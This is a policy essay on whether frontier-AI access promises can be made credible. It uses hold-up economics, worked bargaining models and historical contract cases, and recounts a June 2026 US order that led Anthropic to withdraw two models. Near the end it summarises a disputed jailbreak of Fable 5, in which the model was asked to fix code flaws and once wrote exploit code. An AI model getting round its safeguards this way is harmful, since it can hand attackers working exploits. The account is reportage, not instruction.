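# Can a promise of continued access to frontier AI be made credible?

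## What is exchanged, and why the promise is in doubt

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the leading ones, Chinese developers follow some months behind, and almost every other country has to import them. Governments and policy researchers have therefore taken an interest in access promises, which are commitments by a company or a state to keep supplying frontier models to a partner for years. In return, the partner, which may be a country or an organisation, gives up something that protects it. It might abandon its own AI programme, tie its chip industry to the supplier's, or agree not to buy from the supplier's rivals. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends a mild version of this trade, in which countries offer AI companies their specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access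 to advanced models or computing power.

The promise is in doubt because the partner delivers its side of the deal at the start, while the supplier provides access a little every year. In the later years, the partner depends on a supplier that has already received most of what it wanted. Forethought, a research group, describes this problem in a plan for "middle powers" (loosely, sizeable countries other than the United States and China) to help the United States. Allies could supply chips in return for AI, but the United States might change its mind once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. For that stage, the plan proposes kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres.

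### What the partner gives up

Leverage is whatever lets a partner hurt the supplier or do without it. After giving leverage up, a partner could recover some kinds in days and others perhaps never, and the speed of recovery matters more than how impressive the asset looks at signing.

Of the things a partner might give up, its own frontier AI programme would take the longest to rebuild. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, guesses that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build one, and might deploy a frontier model two years after the programme's launch if things went well. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, because chips get scarcer and the American labs pull further ahead. Few partners have a frontier programme to give up. Most would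 give up the option of starting one, which gets more expensive to exercise over time even if they sign no agreement.

Positions in the chip supply chain work differently. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment. A government that had only pledged not to restrict such exports could reverse its decision within days, though machines already abroad would keep printing chips and the supplier would feel the loss only gradually. Losing the industry itself would be far worse. Leicht doubts that Europe could make its own chips within five years if the United States stopped selling them to it.

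The value of this leverage is uncertain. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, points out that ASML gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, since the United States could retaliate in security, finance and trade. guywj still wants middle powers to pool their chokepoints, which nobody has seriously tried. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using these positions to apply pressure at all, because that would invite a confrontation.

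Sites and electricity for data centres are unusual because the partner's bargaining position improves after it has delivered them. Leicht's benchmark for building a large data centre is 18 to 24 months, so a lab that walks away cannot quickly replace one. *Cut Off* suggests making the power supply conditional on the access guarantee, so that a lab that broke its promise would have an expensive building without electricity. The host could cut the power in an afternoon, but it would still lack a model.

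A partner also gives up the freedom to buy from China, which Forethought regards as the only real alternative to depending on the United States. In principle, this is what a partner could recover fastest, since anyone can download an open Chinese model, but the politics would take longer. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the draft, a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The European Union and several European governments had joined Pax Silica in late June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) observed that the White House was restricting their access to frontier models at the time. Joining gave them some protection against Chinese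 pressure on supply chains, but no promise of access.

Chinese models are an imperfect substitute for American ones. ORF Middle East reports that the American government's testing centre put the Chinese model V4 about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring of 2026. *Fable in Shackles* predicts that Chinese labs under pressure to earn revenue will start closing off their best models.

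### How the models arrive, and who can stop them

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough inference compute (the chips and power needed to run a trained model) can use the model. If the promise is broken, a partner's options depend on where the weights and compute are.

| Form of access | Who can stop it | What the partner has left |
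|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the lab, used over the internet | The lab, or its government by ordering the lab | Whatever the model has already produced |
| Hosted on the partner's soil | The lab or its government; also the partner, by cutting the power | The site, the power supply and perhaps the chips |
| Downloadable weights | Nobody, for copies the partner holds; the developer can withhold the next version | A working model that grows old |

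Most access today is hosted, and policymakers in Washington like that it can be revoked. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* contrasts technology that a country sells and hands over with hosted American models, which can stay under American control for as long as the customer uses them.

Hosting a "sovereign" data centre on its own territory does not guarantee a partner continued access, because a lab that keeps control of the weights and the software can still stop the service. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is spending $20 billion on Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI. Benaich (2025), an investor, notes in his commentary *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* that the project relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

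Downloadable weights come closest to a good that the buyer owns. But Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in the Oxford-led memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses. They also expect security agencies to oppose the release of open models once the models become dangerous enough, which would leave importers with weights that fall further behind the frontier.

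### Hold-up

Economists have studied this kind of bargain for half a century, usually with more ordinary goods. Econlib uses the example of a coal mine that depends on one railway line. Suppose the coal sells for $60 a ton, digging costs $30, opening the mine costs $15 for every ton it will ever yield, and the railway offers to carry the coal for $10. The owner expects a profit of $5 a ton and opens the mine. The $15 can't be recovered after that, so the owner will keep digging as long as freight costs less than $30, and the railway can nearly triple its price without losing its customer.

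This is a hold-up: one side demands better terms after the other has made a commitment that it cannot cheaply undo. The mine is a relationship-specific investment, meaning spending that loses much of its value if the relationship with one particular party ends. The owner's fallback is what he would have if the deal ended, which here is a mine with no railway. A second railway would improve his fallback, and the most he could lose if the deal ended would be the difference between the two railways' prices. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the classic treatment of hold-ups.

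A careful owner would first ask for a long contract. Benjamin Klein later asked why far-sighted parties still run into hold-ups. As the economist Peter Klein (2009) summarizes his answer in *That Great Klein (1996) Paper*, they deliberately leave gaps in their contracts because, beyond some point, filling a gap costs more than it is worth.

When a contract for frontier AI is signed, the product it will cover for most of its term does not exist yet. Leicht proposes promising parity, meaning that the partner's market gets whatever the American commercial market gets. That is sensible drafting, but it does not guarantee the partner access if Americans lose access too. When an American order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers in June 2026, Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this was "perfectly compliant with access parity". He is right in a narrow sense, but the order singled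 out foreigners, and Brookings explains that Americans lost the model too only because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time.

The partner wants a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest or because breaking it will be impossible. The promiser's sincerity at signing has little effect on whether the promise is credible.

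### Gouged, pinched or cut off

A supplier can also break its promise to varying degrees. Leicht's February 2026 essay *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three levels of risk and compares each with a familiar exporter.

A predatory software company gouges its customers by gradually raising prices and, the next year, withholding the full-powered version. Customers can protect themselves by building applications so that one model can replace another, which lets them switch vendors.

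In pinching, the supplier reduces the volume it sells, much as OPEC does with oil, either to raise prices or to free up chips for a large training run or for customers at home. Buyers can reduce the risk by using providers in several countries or by owning data centres, though owning them is expensive.

A cutoff is a complete withdrawal of access, with Russia as the model. Leicht calls it a nuclear option that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. He thinks no importer can remove the risk entirely. An importer can reduce it by running its national-security applications on secure domestic infrastructure and by keeping a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, in business somewhere among its allies.

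Unlike oil, hosted AI cannot be stored. A country can stockpile oil in a good year and use it in a bad one, but hosted AI is a service that chips perform at the moment of use, so capacity left idle in March cannot be used in April. Leicht adds in *Cut Off* that this also makes hosted AI different from licensed software. Another copy of an office program costs Microsoft almost nothing, whereas each new user of a frontier model takes up computing power that the lab could have given to someone else. Falling costs do not solve this problem for the importer, because they make last year's capability cheaper, while each new frontier model tends to cost more to run than the one before.

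Pinching may be the worst of these for anyone trying to make a promise hold. Everybody notices a cutoff, and it damages the supplier's reputation. But a supplier that slows deliveries can blame a shortage of chips, and the partner may not be able to prove that the supplier broke its promise. Leicht warns that exporters can always feign such constraints outside the terms of any contract.

### Two promisers

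The supplier consists of two parties, the lab that runs the model and the state whose law governs the lab. A lab usually wants to sell. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that labs recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He adds that investors in American data centres are counting on customers worldwide.

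The state may cut off access against the provider's wishes. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the June 2026 suspension began when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models. Anthropic did not want to lose those customers. Axios reported that, after lifting the controls, the department kept the power to withdraw access again. Good relations with Washington don't remove this risk either. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cautions that siding with a superpower does not guarantee the best models in a crisis.

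Labs also withhold supply for their own reasons. They worry about misuse, chip shortages, and distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Sometimes the reason is a commercial dispute. Tunguz (2026) reports that OpenAI notified Cursor, a maker of coding software, that Cursor would lose access on 12 November 2026, and that OpenAI cited its experience of Elon Musk's companies breaking contracts.

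Access continues only while both promisers, the lab and the state, allow it, and the risk of losing it accumulates over a long term. Suppose each has a 5% chance of stopping supply in any given year, independently of the other. A promise that depended on the lab alone would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the state's consent is also needed, the chance falls to about 36%.

The two risks are probably linked, and Leicht's advice depends on that link. He would rather see partners sign with labs than with the American government, which he considers volatile and inclined to bring unrelated disputes into technology deals. A lab that has invested in a partner's data centres has a reason to lobby Washington on the partner's behalf. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a lab would be powerless once the government had decided. Leicht replied that lobbying can protect ordinary commercial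 access, where security worries are modest, but conceded that access to the restricted models would also require shared security standards.

### Import or build

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, predicted that firms will start making what they used to buy when the danger of hold-up is serious. Cision's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2009* (2009) notes that the evidence supports him, since firms bring a transaction in-house more often when the assets are more specific to one relationship. For a country, this means training its own frontier model, and whether that is possible is in dispute.

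In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot realistically build frontier AI of their own. Frontier development takes capital, energy, chips and talent, and earlier construction has already determined who has them. Even the most ambitious middle-power projects would only match the American capacity of a year ago, and American capacity keeps growing. He is even more critical of national champions that aim slightly lower, because a government that has put a few hundred million into one will keep waiting for results and may push its own firms to use inferior models in the meantime.

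Abecassis and colleagues accept most of this for countries acting alone. By their figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves everyone else to choose between dependency (adopting foreign systems) and weakness (going without). But training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so a group can share an expense that no member could afford alone. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This is a generous count of possible recruits, since it includes a Canadian who has spent his career in California.

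The cost estimates differ widely because they cover different things. The Oxford memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, and it specifies in a note that these figures are for one run and one cluster. Leicht's $500 billion covers four years of a working laboratory, including its failed experiments and the coding agents its researchers would use. Chips and data centres alone account for $275–300 billion of that. A treasury that budgeted from the memo's chart might be short by a factor of ten.

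By June 2026 Leicht had moved some way towards the other camp. *The Moonshot* treats a joint frontier model as feasible if governments commit the money at the outset, but predicts that they won't. The United States could withhold chips or coding agents, or lure members away one at a time. On the Oxford side, two contributors to the memo, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, restated the case in August in *Access is Not Safety*. They argue that a partnership would also give its members a say in how developers train and control the models, which no import deal offers. But they concede that Europe has roughly a tenth of America's working AI compute, and that the newest methods of spreading one training run across several countries remain unproven at the largest scale. The remaining disagreement is more about political will than engineering.

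Europe would still depend on American chips if it built its own frontier AI. But chips already in its data centres would keep working after an export ban, whereas access to a hosted model can end within hours.

The cheaper fallback, keeping Mistral as a joint reserve, now looks worse. Leicht suggested it for European allies in February, but four months later he argued that developers like Mistral stay close to the frontier by observing and copying it, and so would fall behind if the United States closed off its best models, just when their customers needed them. guywj proposes a compromise in which a coalition first bargains with its pooled chokepoints, then becomes a building project if the bargaining fails. By Leicht's figures, two years of bargaining would raise the cost of that project to at least $900 billion.

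## When does keeping the promise pay? A worked model

Suppose a country decides to import access to frontier models. The access is worth 10 to the country and costs the supplier 1 to provide. (All figures are invented, in billions of dollars a year.) If talks failed, the country could fall back on its own second-rank developer and a rival seller, which together would give it 6. The supplier's fallback is zero. The two sides split equally whatever a deal adds beyond their fallbacks.

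A deal creates a net value of 10 − 1 = 9, which is 3 more than the partner's fallback of 6. The partner gets its 6 plus half of that 3, or 6 + (10 − 1 − 6)/2 = 7.5. So it pays 2.5 for something worth 10, and the supplier keeps 1.5 after costs.

Now the supplier asks the partner to close its developer and stop buying from the rival. Agreeing would cut the partner's fallback to 2, and at the next negotiation it would get only 2 + (10 − 1 − 2)/2 = 5.5. The price would rise from 2.5 to 4.5, even though the models would be no better and would cost no more to run.

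Suppose the surrender is also worth 3 a year to the supplier, perhaps because a competitor disappears. Together the two sides would be 3 better off, but the partner would still refuse because its own share would fall by 2. This requires no dishonesty, only that the partner expects the supplier to bargain as hard after the surrender as before.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian, in their 1978 paper on hold-ups, called the amount at stake an appropriable quasi-rent, which is roughly what one side can take from the other before the other would rather walk away. If the supplier promised to hold the price at 2.5, the partner would receive 7.5 and have only 2 to fall back on, so as much as 5.5 a year would be at risk. The supplier would take 2 of that under equal bargaining, and nearly all of it if it could dictate terms.

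Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used the same equal-splitting rule in a 1986 paper on ownership. The owner of an asset decides whatever a contract leaves open. Ownership therefore improves a party's fallback, and it makes sense to give it to the party whose investment matters most. In the example, raising the partner's fallback by 1 raises what it gets by 0.5, even if it never uses the fallback. This is the case for putting model weights in escrow, where a third party would hold them for the partner. If the weights raised the partner's fallback from 2 to 4, it would get 6.5 instead of 5.5.

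Ownership cannot protect a partner that provides know-how in exchange for access. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) links hold-up to an old problem in selling information: a buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. A country that taught the supplier to make a scarce chip component would be in the seller's position, with nothing left to withdraw if the supplier cut off its access.

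The supplier could avoid the need for a promise by paying the partner for the surrender when it happens. If both sides value next year's money at 90% of this year's, a permanent loss of 2 a year is worth 20 today. The supplier gains 5 a year (2 from the higher price and 3 from the surrender itself), which is worth 50, so any payment between 20 and 50 would leave both better off. But such a payment compensates the partner only for a higher price. If the partner expected a cutoff, its yearly payoff would fall from 7.5 to 2, a loss worth 55 today, which is more than the supplier would gain from the surrender.

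### The condition for keeping a promise

Suppose instead that the supplier promises to hold the price at 2.5, and the partner believes the promise and gives up its leverage. Each year after that, the supplier can keep its promise or break it. Breaking it brings a one-off gain, G, for example from diverting the partner's computing capacity to a customer who will pay more during a chip shortage. Afterwards the supplier is worse off by L each year, because the partner leaves or cooperates less.

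The supplier gives next year's money a weight δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1, and gives the following year's money a weight of δ², and so on. Its future losses are therefore worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). It may also forfeit a hostage worth H, meaning something of value that it loses by breaking its promise. Keeping the promise pays if

G ≤ δL/(1 − δ) + H.

If a partner can rebuild its developer and leave, the supplier stands to lose its profit of 1.5 and the 3 it gets from the surrender, so L is 4.5. A partner with no way to rebuild can only buy a little less of something else, so L is 0.5.

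| | Partner that can leave | Partner that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's yearly loss after breaking the promise (L) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest δ that protects the promise when G = 4 and H = 0 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Largest gain the supplier would pass up at δ = 0.9 with no hostage | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| Hostage needed at δ = 0.9 if a crisis raises G to 20 | None | 15.5 |

In a quiet year, a patient supplier keeps both promises. In a crisis that raises the gain to 20, it still keeps the first but breaks the second, unless it stands to lose a hostage worth at least 15.5. That is more than six years of the partner's payments. A partner that has given up all its leverage may therefore learn very little from years of good service about what will happen in an emergency.

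The value of δ depends on both the supplier's patience and whether it expects to still be serving this customer next year. Suppose a lab discounts future money at 5% a year and sees a 5% chance that its government will end the business even if the lab keeps its promise. Its δ is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90, which is just enough for it to keep the second promise in a quiet year. If the chance of government intervention is 10%, δ falls to 0.86 and the lab breaks the promise even without a crisis. So an unreliable government makes its labs less reliable too, because they have less future business to lose.

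The 0.5 for the captive partner favors the supplier because it assumes that the supplier breaks its word once and then goes back to charging 2.5. If the supplier instead used the breach to move the partner permanently to the renegotiated price of 4.5, it would earn 2 more each year. L would become −1.5, meaning that the supplier would keep profiting after the breach itself. At δ = 0.9, it would then take a hostage of 17.5 to deter the supplier from breaching for even the ordinary gain of 4.

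For the other partner, the 4.5 assumes that it can leave within a year, but the threat to leave can work even if leaving takes much longer. Suppose the partner needs seven years to rebuild, and the supplier loses only 0.5 a year until then. At δ = 0.9 the supplier's losses are worth 21.7, so it still keeps its promise in the crisis. If rebuilding takes eight years, the losses fall to just under 20 and the supplier breaks its promise. A partner therefore needs a believable plan for a frontier programme, though it doesn't need to have the programme ready.

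The partner's threat to leave is hard to make believable. Once it had rebuilt its developer, the partner would get 6 on its own but 7.5 if it returned to the supplier on the old terms. A supplier that expected the partner to return would hardly fear its leaving. The threat is stronger if the partner can go to another seller that offers nearly as good a deal.

The supplier must also expect the partner to notice a breach. If the partner would catch a breach only half the time, the supplier would count only half of its future losses and half of the hostage. The crisis gain of 20 would still be slightly too small for the supplier to break the first promise, because half of 40.5 is 20.25. But the captive partner would lose its protection even in a quiet year. Pinching is therefore harder to deter than a cutoff, because the partner is less likely to notice it.

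### What makes a good hostage

Oliver Williamson brought the word "hostage" into economics in a 1983 paper on how firms use them to support trade. He pointed out that whoever holds the hostage may be tempted to keep it, and suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the plainer one. The best hostage is valuable to the giver and nearly worthless to the holder, who then has no reason to falsely accuse the giver of breaking the deal. A data centre full of useful chips is a poor hostage because the holder can use it. A gas pipeline is better, and it commits both seller and buyer, since neither can use it for much else.

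*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelmingly superior AI to threaten their survival. A lab's customers have less to fear, but the same reasoning applies. In the paper's simplest game, an aggressive state keeps its word only if the harm it would suffer for breaking it is at least as large as the whole gain from attacking. This is the condition above with L set to zero, because a state that has crushed its rivals has no future dealings with them to protect.

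Their paper also explains why expensive gestures prove so little. If a state spends the same money whether or not it later keeps its word, the spending cannot affect that later choice. An aggressive state will spend it too, since it has more to gain than a restrained one from being believed. A lab's investment in the partner's country therefore supports an access promise only to the extent that the lab would lose the investment by breaking its word.

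Patell and Guest see more hope in a deposit that the promiser gets back for good behaviour. But the promiser can behave well until the refund arrives and then break its word. They suggest that the promiser instead leave valuable property with the deposit holder indefinitely and keep using it, for instance by housing American AI chips abroad and running them remotely.

### Coal, cable television and car bodies

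Economists' best test of the theory comes from the American coal industry, because a power station at the mouth of a mine is clearly tied to that mine. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities, lasting from one to fifty years. Contracts for power stations at the mine mouth, where the firms had the most to lose from a second negotiation, were on average 12 to 16 years longer than the others.

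The pattern also holds in reverse, since a utility with more suppliers to choose from has less need for a long contract. *Determinants of Contract Duration*, by Kozhevnikova and Lange, examined 1,914 coal contracts signed before 1999 and found that they got shorter as railway deregulation and new environmental rules gave both sides more trading partners. According to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, the average length fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s.

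Firms choose their sites and their contracts together, so these correlations could mislead. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) got closer to cause and effect by using the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which changed how closely utilities were tied to particular coal. Where the ties loosened, contracts became shorter and were more likely to fix the price. Utilities also use long contracts to protect themselves against uncertain prices, as well as against hold-up. A study by the economist Jha, covered in the trade article *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants*, found that they sign longer contracts when spot prices are uncertain. He estimated that they could have saved $2.9 billion a year by buying all their coal on the spot market, and at least part of that premium was for price certainty.

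Prior dealings also seem to matter. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, largely confirmed the theory for mines in the western United States, but firms that had traded with each other before signed shorter contracts. A plausible reading is that their experience with each other replaced some of the formal contract terms.

This evidence shows only that firms want long contracts, not that the contracts work. A better test came in the mid-1980s, when coal prices fell and utilities could have saved money by breaking their old contracts, so their G had jumped. Joskow examined that episode in several papers, including *The performance of long term contracts* (Joskow 1989). According to Kozhevnikova and Lange, he concluded that mines and power stations preferred to honour their contracts rather than renegotiate, break them or go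 to court. That is encouraging, but both sides knew that a court could make a defaulter pay.

Coal firms could also merge, a remedy that countries lack. A power station next to a mine is about six times as likely as other coal-burning stations to have the same owner as its mine, according to the Nobel Prize's *Economic governance* (2009).

Cable television shows what restrains a supplier when the customer cannot easily replace it. Crocker and Masten (1996) review studies of American towns that auctioned the right to run a local cable network. Once the winner had laid its cables, it was hard to replace, and only 7 of 3,516 communities had failed to renew with their existing company. Such dependence seems to make hold-up easy. Oakland suffered one kind in the 1970s, when disputes broke out over price and quality and the city could not or would not replace the operator.

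Yet the economist Mark Zupan found that operators seldom reneged. He credited their reputations, penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power and the threat that a city would run its own network. In the model, penalty clauses raise H, and the others raise L. Robin Prager's survey of 221 communities supports the point about reputation. Towns were happier with companies that ran more than twenty systems and so had more customers to lose. But more than a fifth of the communities reported serious disputes, construction delays, poor service or other problems. Crocker and Masten add that nobody can say whether that rate is good or bad without a comparison to regulated networks.

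Fisher Body's hold-up of General Motors, the most famous in the textbooks, may never have happened. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher, and in 1926 it took over the company completely. The contract tied General Motors to Fisher so that Fisher would be willing to invest. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that this backfired when demand for closed cars rose sharply, because Fisher exploited its position by charging too much and refusing to build plants next to those of General Motors.

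In 2000 Ronald Coase, who had won the Nobel prize for explaining why firms exist, went back to the records and rejected this story. He found that Fisher had put plants near General Motors, and that General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919. Other economists reached similar conclusions that year, but Klein has defended a revised version of the hold-up story. The terms of the deal suggest that both sides had thought about the danger. According to *Contracting on time*, Fisher got ten years of exclusive dealing, but the Fisher brothers also received a share of the profits and, for five years, half of the voting rights. A supplier that shares in the profits has less to gain from a breach. If Coase is right, the case is a better argument for using shared ownership to prevent a hold-up than it is an example of one.

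### When the supplier changes

Unlike coal mines and cable companies, frontier labs and their governments might become a hundred times more powerful during a contract. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that deters a state today must still deter it after AI has made it far richer and less dependent on others, when sums that are large today may seem trivial.

They cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that such a shift can cause bargaining to fail and war to break out even if each side knows everything about the other. The declining side fights early because the rising side can't commit to being generous later. Instead of fighting, the partner in an access deal can refuse the deal while its fallback is still worth 6. Its position is odder than that of Powell's declining state because signing the deal would cause part of its decline.

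A power shift also makes past good behaviour less reliable as evidence of future good behaviour. Suppose the gain from breaking the first promise starts at 4 and grows by 30% a year, reaching 42.4 in the tenth year and staying there. That is just above the 40.5 that future business is worth to the supplier. The supplier could gain 32.6 by breaking the promise in the ninth year, but it does better by waiting a year, because it then gains 42.4, worth 38.2 in ninth-year money, as well as another year of business. The partner therefore sees the supplier keep its promise for nine years, even though it was always going to break it in the tenth.

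A hostage would therefore have to grow along with the supplier's temptation to break its promise, and Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the American economy grows. They also point out that a commitment may only have to last until the other side catches up. An access promise that held for six years could be worth having if the partner expected several competing sellers by then. It would be worth much less if the partner had let its own engineers leave in the meantime.

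The type shift problem, in their terms, is that the promiser may come to want something different. Elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps especially once they have the power to do as they like. A promise that was sincere and sensible at signing must then be kept by someone who didn't make it or who no longer wants the same things.

By their formula, trust makes sense only if p ≤ c/V, where p is the chance of such a change, c is the cost of refusing to trust, and V is the cost of trusting wrongly. In the example, a supplier that only holds the price at 2.5 leaves the partner with the same 7.5 as before, so the partner shouldn't accept any risk. If the supplier instead hands over half of the surrender's value by cutting the price to 1, the partner gets 9 when the promise holds, and refusing costs it 1.5. Betrayal costs the partner 3.5 if the supplier reverts to hard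 bargaining and 7 if it cuts the partner off, so the partner can tolerate at most a 43% chance of the first or a 21% chance of the second.

Those percentages assume that betrayal happens at the start or never. Suppose instead that each year there is a 5% chance that a new government will permanently abandon the promise. With later years discounted at δ = 0.9, the partner can expect an average of about 7.9 a year if the danger is a price rise and about 6.8 if it is a cutoff. Refusing the deal guarantees 7.5, so at this level of risk the deal is worth signing only if the danger is a price rise.

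### Where states break the assumptions

The model assumes that the same decision-maker gets the gain from breaking the promise and bears the loss. But when a state orders a lab to stop serving foreigners, the state gets any security benefit and the lab loses the customers. If the surrender consisted of buying from nobody else, most of the 4.5 a year also goes to the lab. At δ = 0.9, a government that cared about only 1 of that 4.5 would break the promise for any gain above 9, even if the lab comfortably met the condition for keeping it.

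The person in government who decides whether to keep the promise may leave office before the consequences of breaking it arrive. A minister who has an even chance of losing office each year, and who doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a δ of at most 0.5. That is barely high enough to sustain the first promise in a quiet year, and too low in a crisis. Civil servants, parliaments and treaties can lengthen the government's horizon, but they aren't in the model.

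A state can also change the rules that bind it. Private firms can expect a judge to enforce a penalty clause, but a government may be able to legislate away a clause it finds inconvenient. Crocker and Masten describe the same worry among companies that build telephone and power networks, which will invest only if they trust the authorities not to take their returns later by forcing prices down. Licences protect these companies better than ordinary regulation does, but make it harder to adapt when circumstances change. An access treaty would involve the same trade-off, for a product that changes every few months.

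Punishment is less dependable between states too. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments can retaliate only if the United States still needs something from them. In the model, a wronged partner can leave without further trouble, but a real one might also depend on the supplier's state for its defence or its export markets. If leaving would put those at risk, it may stay, which would put the supplier's L closer to 0.5 than to 4.5.

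Finally, G has no natural upper limit in a war or a major cyberattack. A government that believes a model could decide the outcome will not weigh the model's value against ten years of subscription revenue, and that is also when the partner will want the model most. No affordable hostage would be large enough to outweigh G in that case. A fallback that the partner controls would at least limit the partner's losses.

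## The eighteen days in June 2026 when two models were withdrawn

An American order in force from 12 to 30 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer. Foreign customers had no part in the dispute and could do little to end it, so the episode is good evidence of how well a lab's promise holds up when its government objects. It was a fairly mild test, because the models had been out for only three days.

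### From a voluntary scheme to a ban

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the voluntary scheme it created. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order included an express disclaimer that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing of new models.

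That same day, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Anthropic supplied Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers found them. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026), the recipients were in more than 15 countries and included healthcare, power and water organisations.

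On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had both helped to probe those safeguards before the launch.

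The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. From that moment, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The disclaimer of ten days earlier did not prevent this, because it applied only to the executive order and Lutnick was using a different law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the restriction covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, along with organisations incorporated elsewhere. It applied regardless of where users were or whether their countries were US allies. Even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access.

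Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms. A login or a credit card does not reveal citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, raises the further difficulty that many people use a model indirectly, through office software or automated agents that pass their requests along. So within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

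Customers lost the newest models but could still use the company's others, including Opus 4.8, the best of the previous generation. In the worked model, where a year of access is worth 10, a partner that lost all access for eighteen days would lose about 0.5. A customer who could do most of its work with Opus 4.8 lost less. A ban of the same length during a major cyberattack could do far more harm.

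### A dangerous flaw or a trivial one

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's summary of an account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

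Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws were minor and already known. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could do the same, and named eight, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

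Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Anthropic's tests are the more detailed evidence available to outsiders, though the company had an incentive to run tests that would clear its product.

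If Anthropic is right, the government interrupted a service with hundreds of millions of users over a weakness that a Chinese model also had. In terms of the theoretical model, the government gained very little by breaking the promise, and did so anyway because others bore most of the loss. If the government is right, a lab refused to repair a dangerous product. A foreign customer would have lost access in either case.

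### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They take effect immediately and without public consultation. Kessler told the committee that they also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department, which manages America's alliances, therefore had no formal say before the allies lost access.

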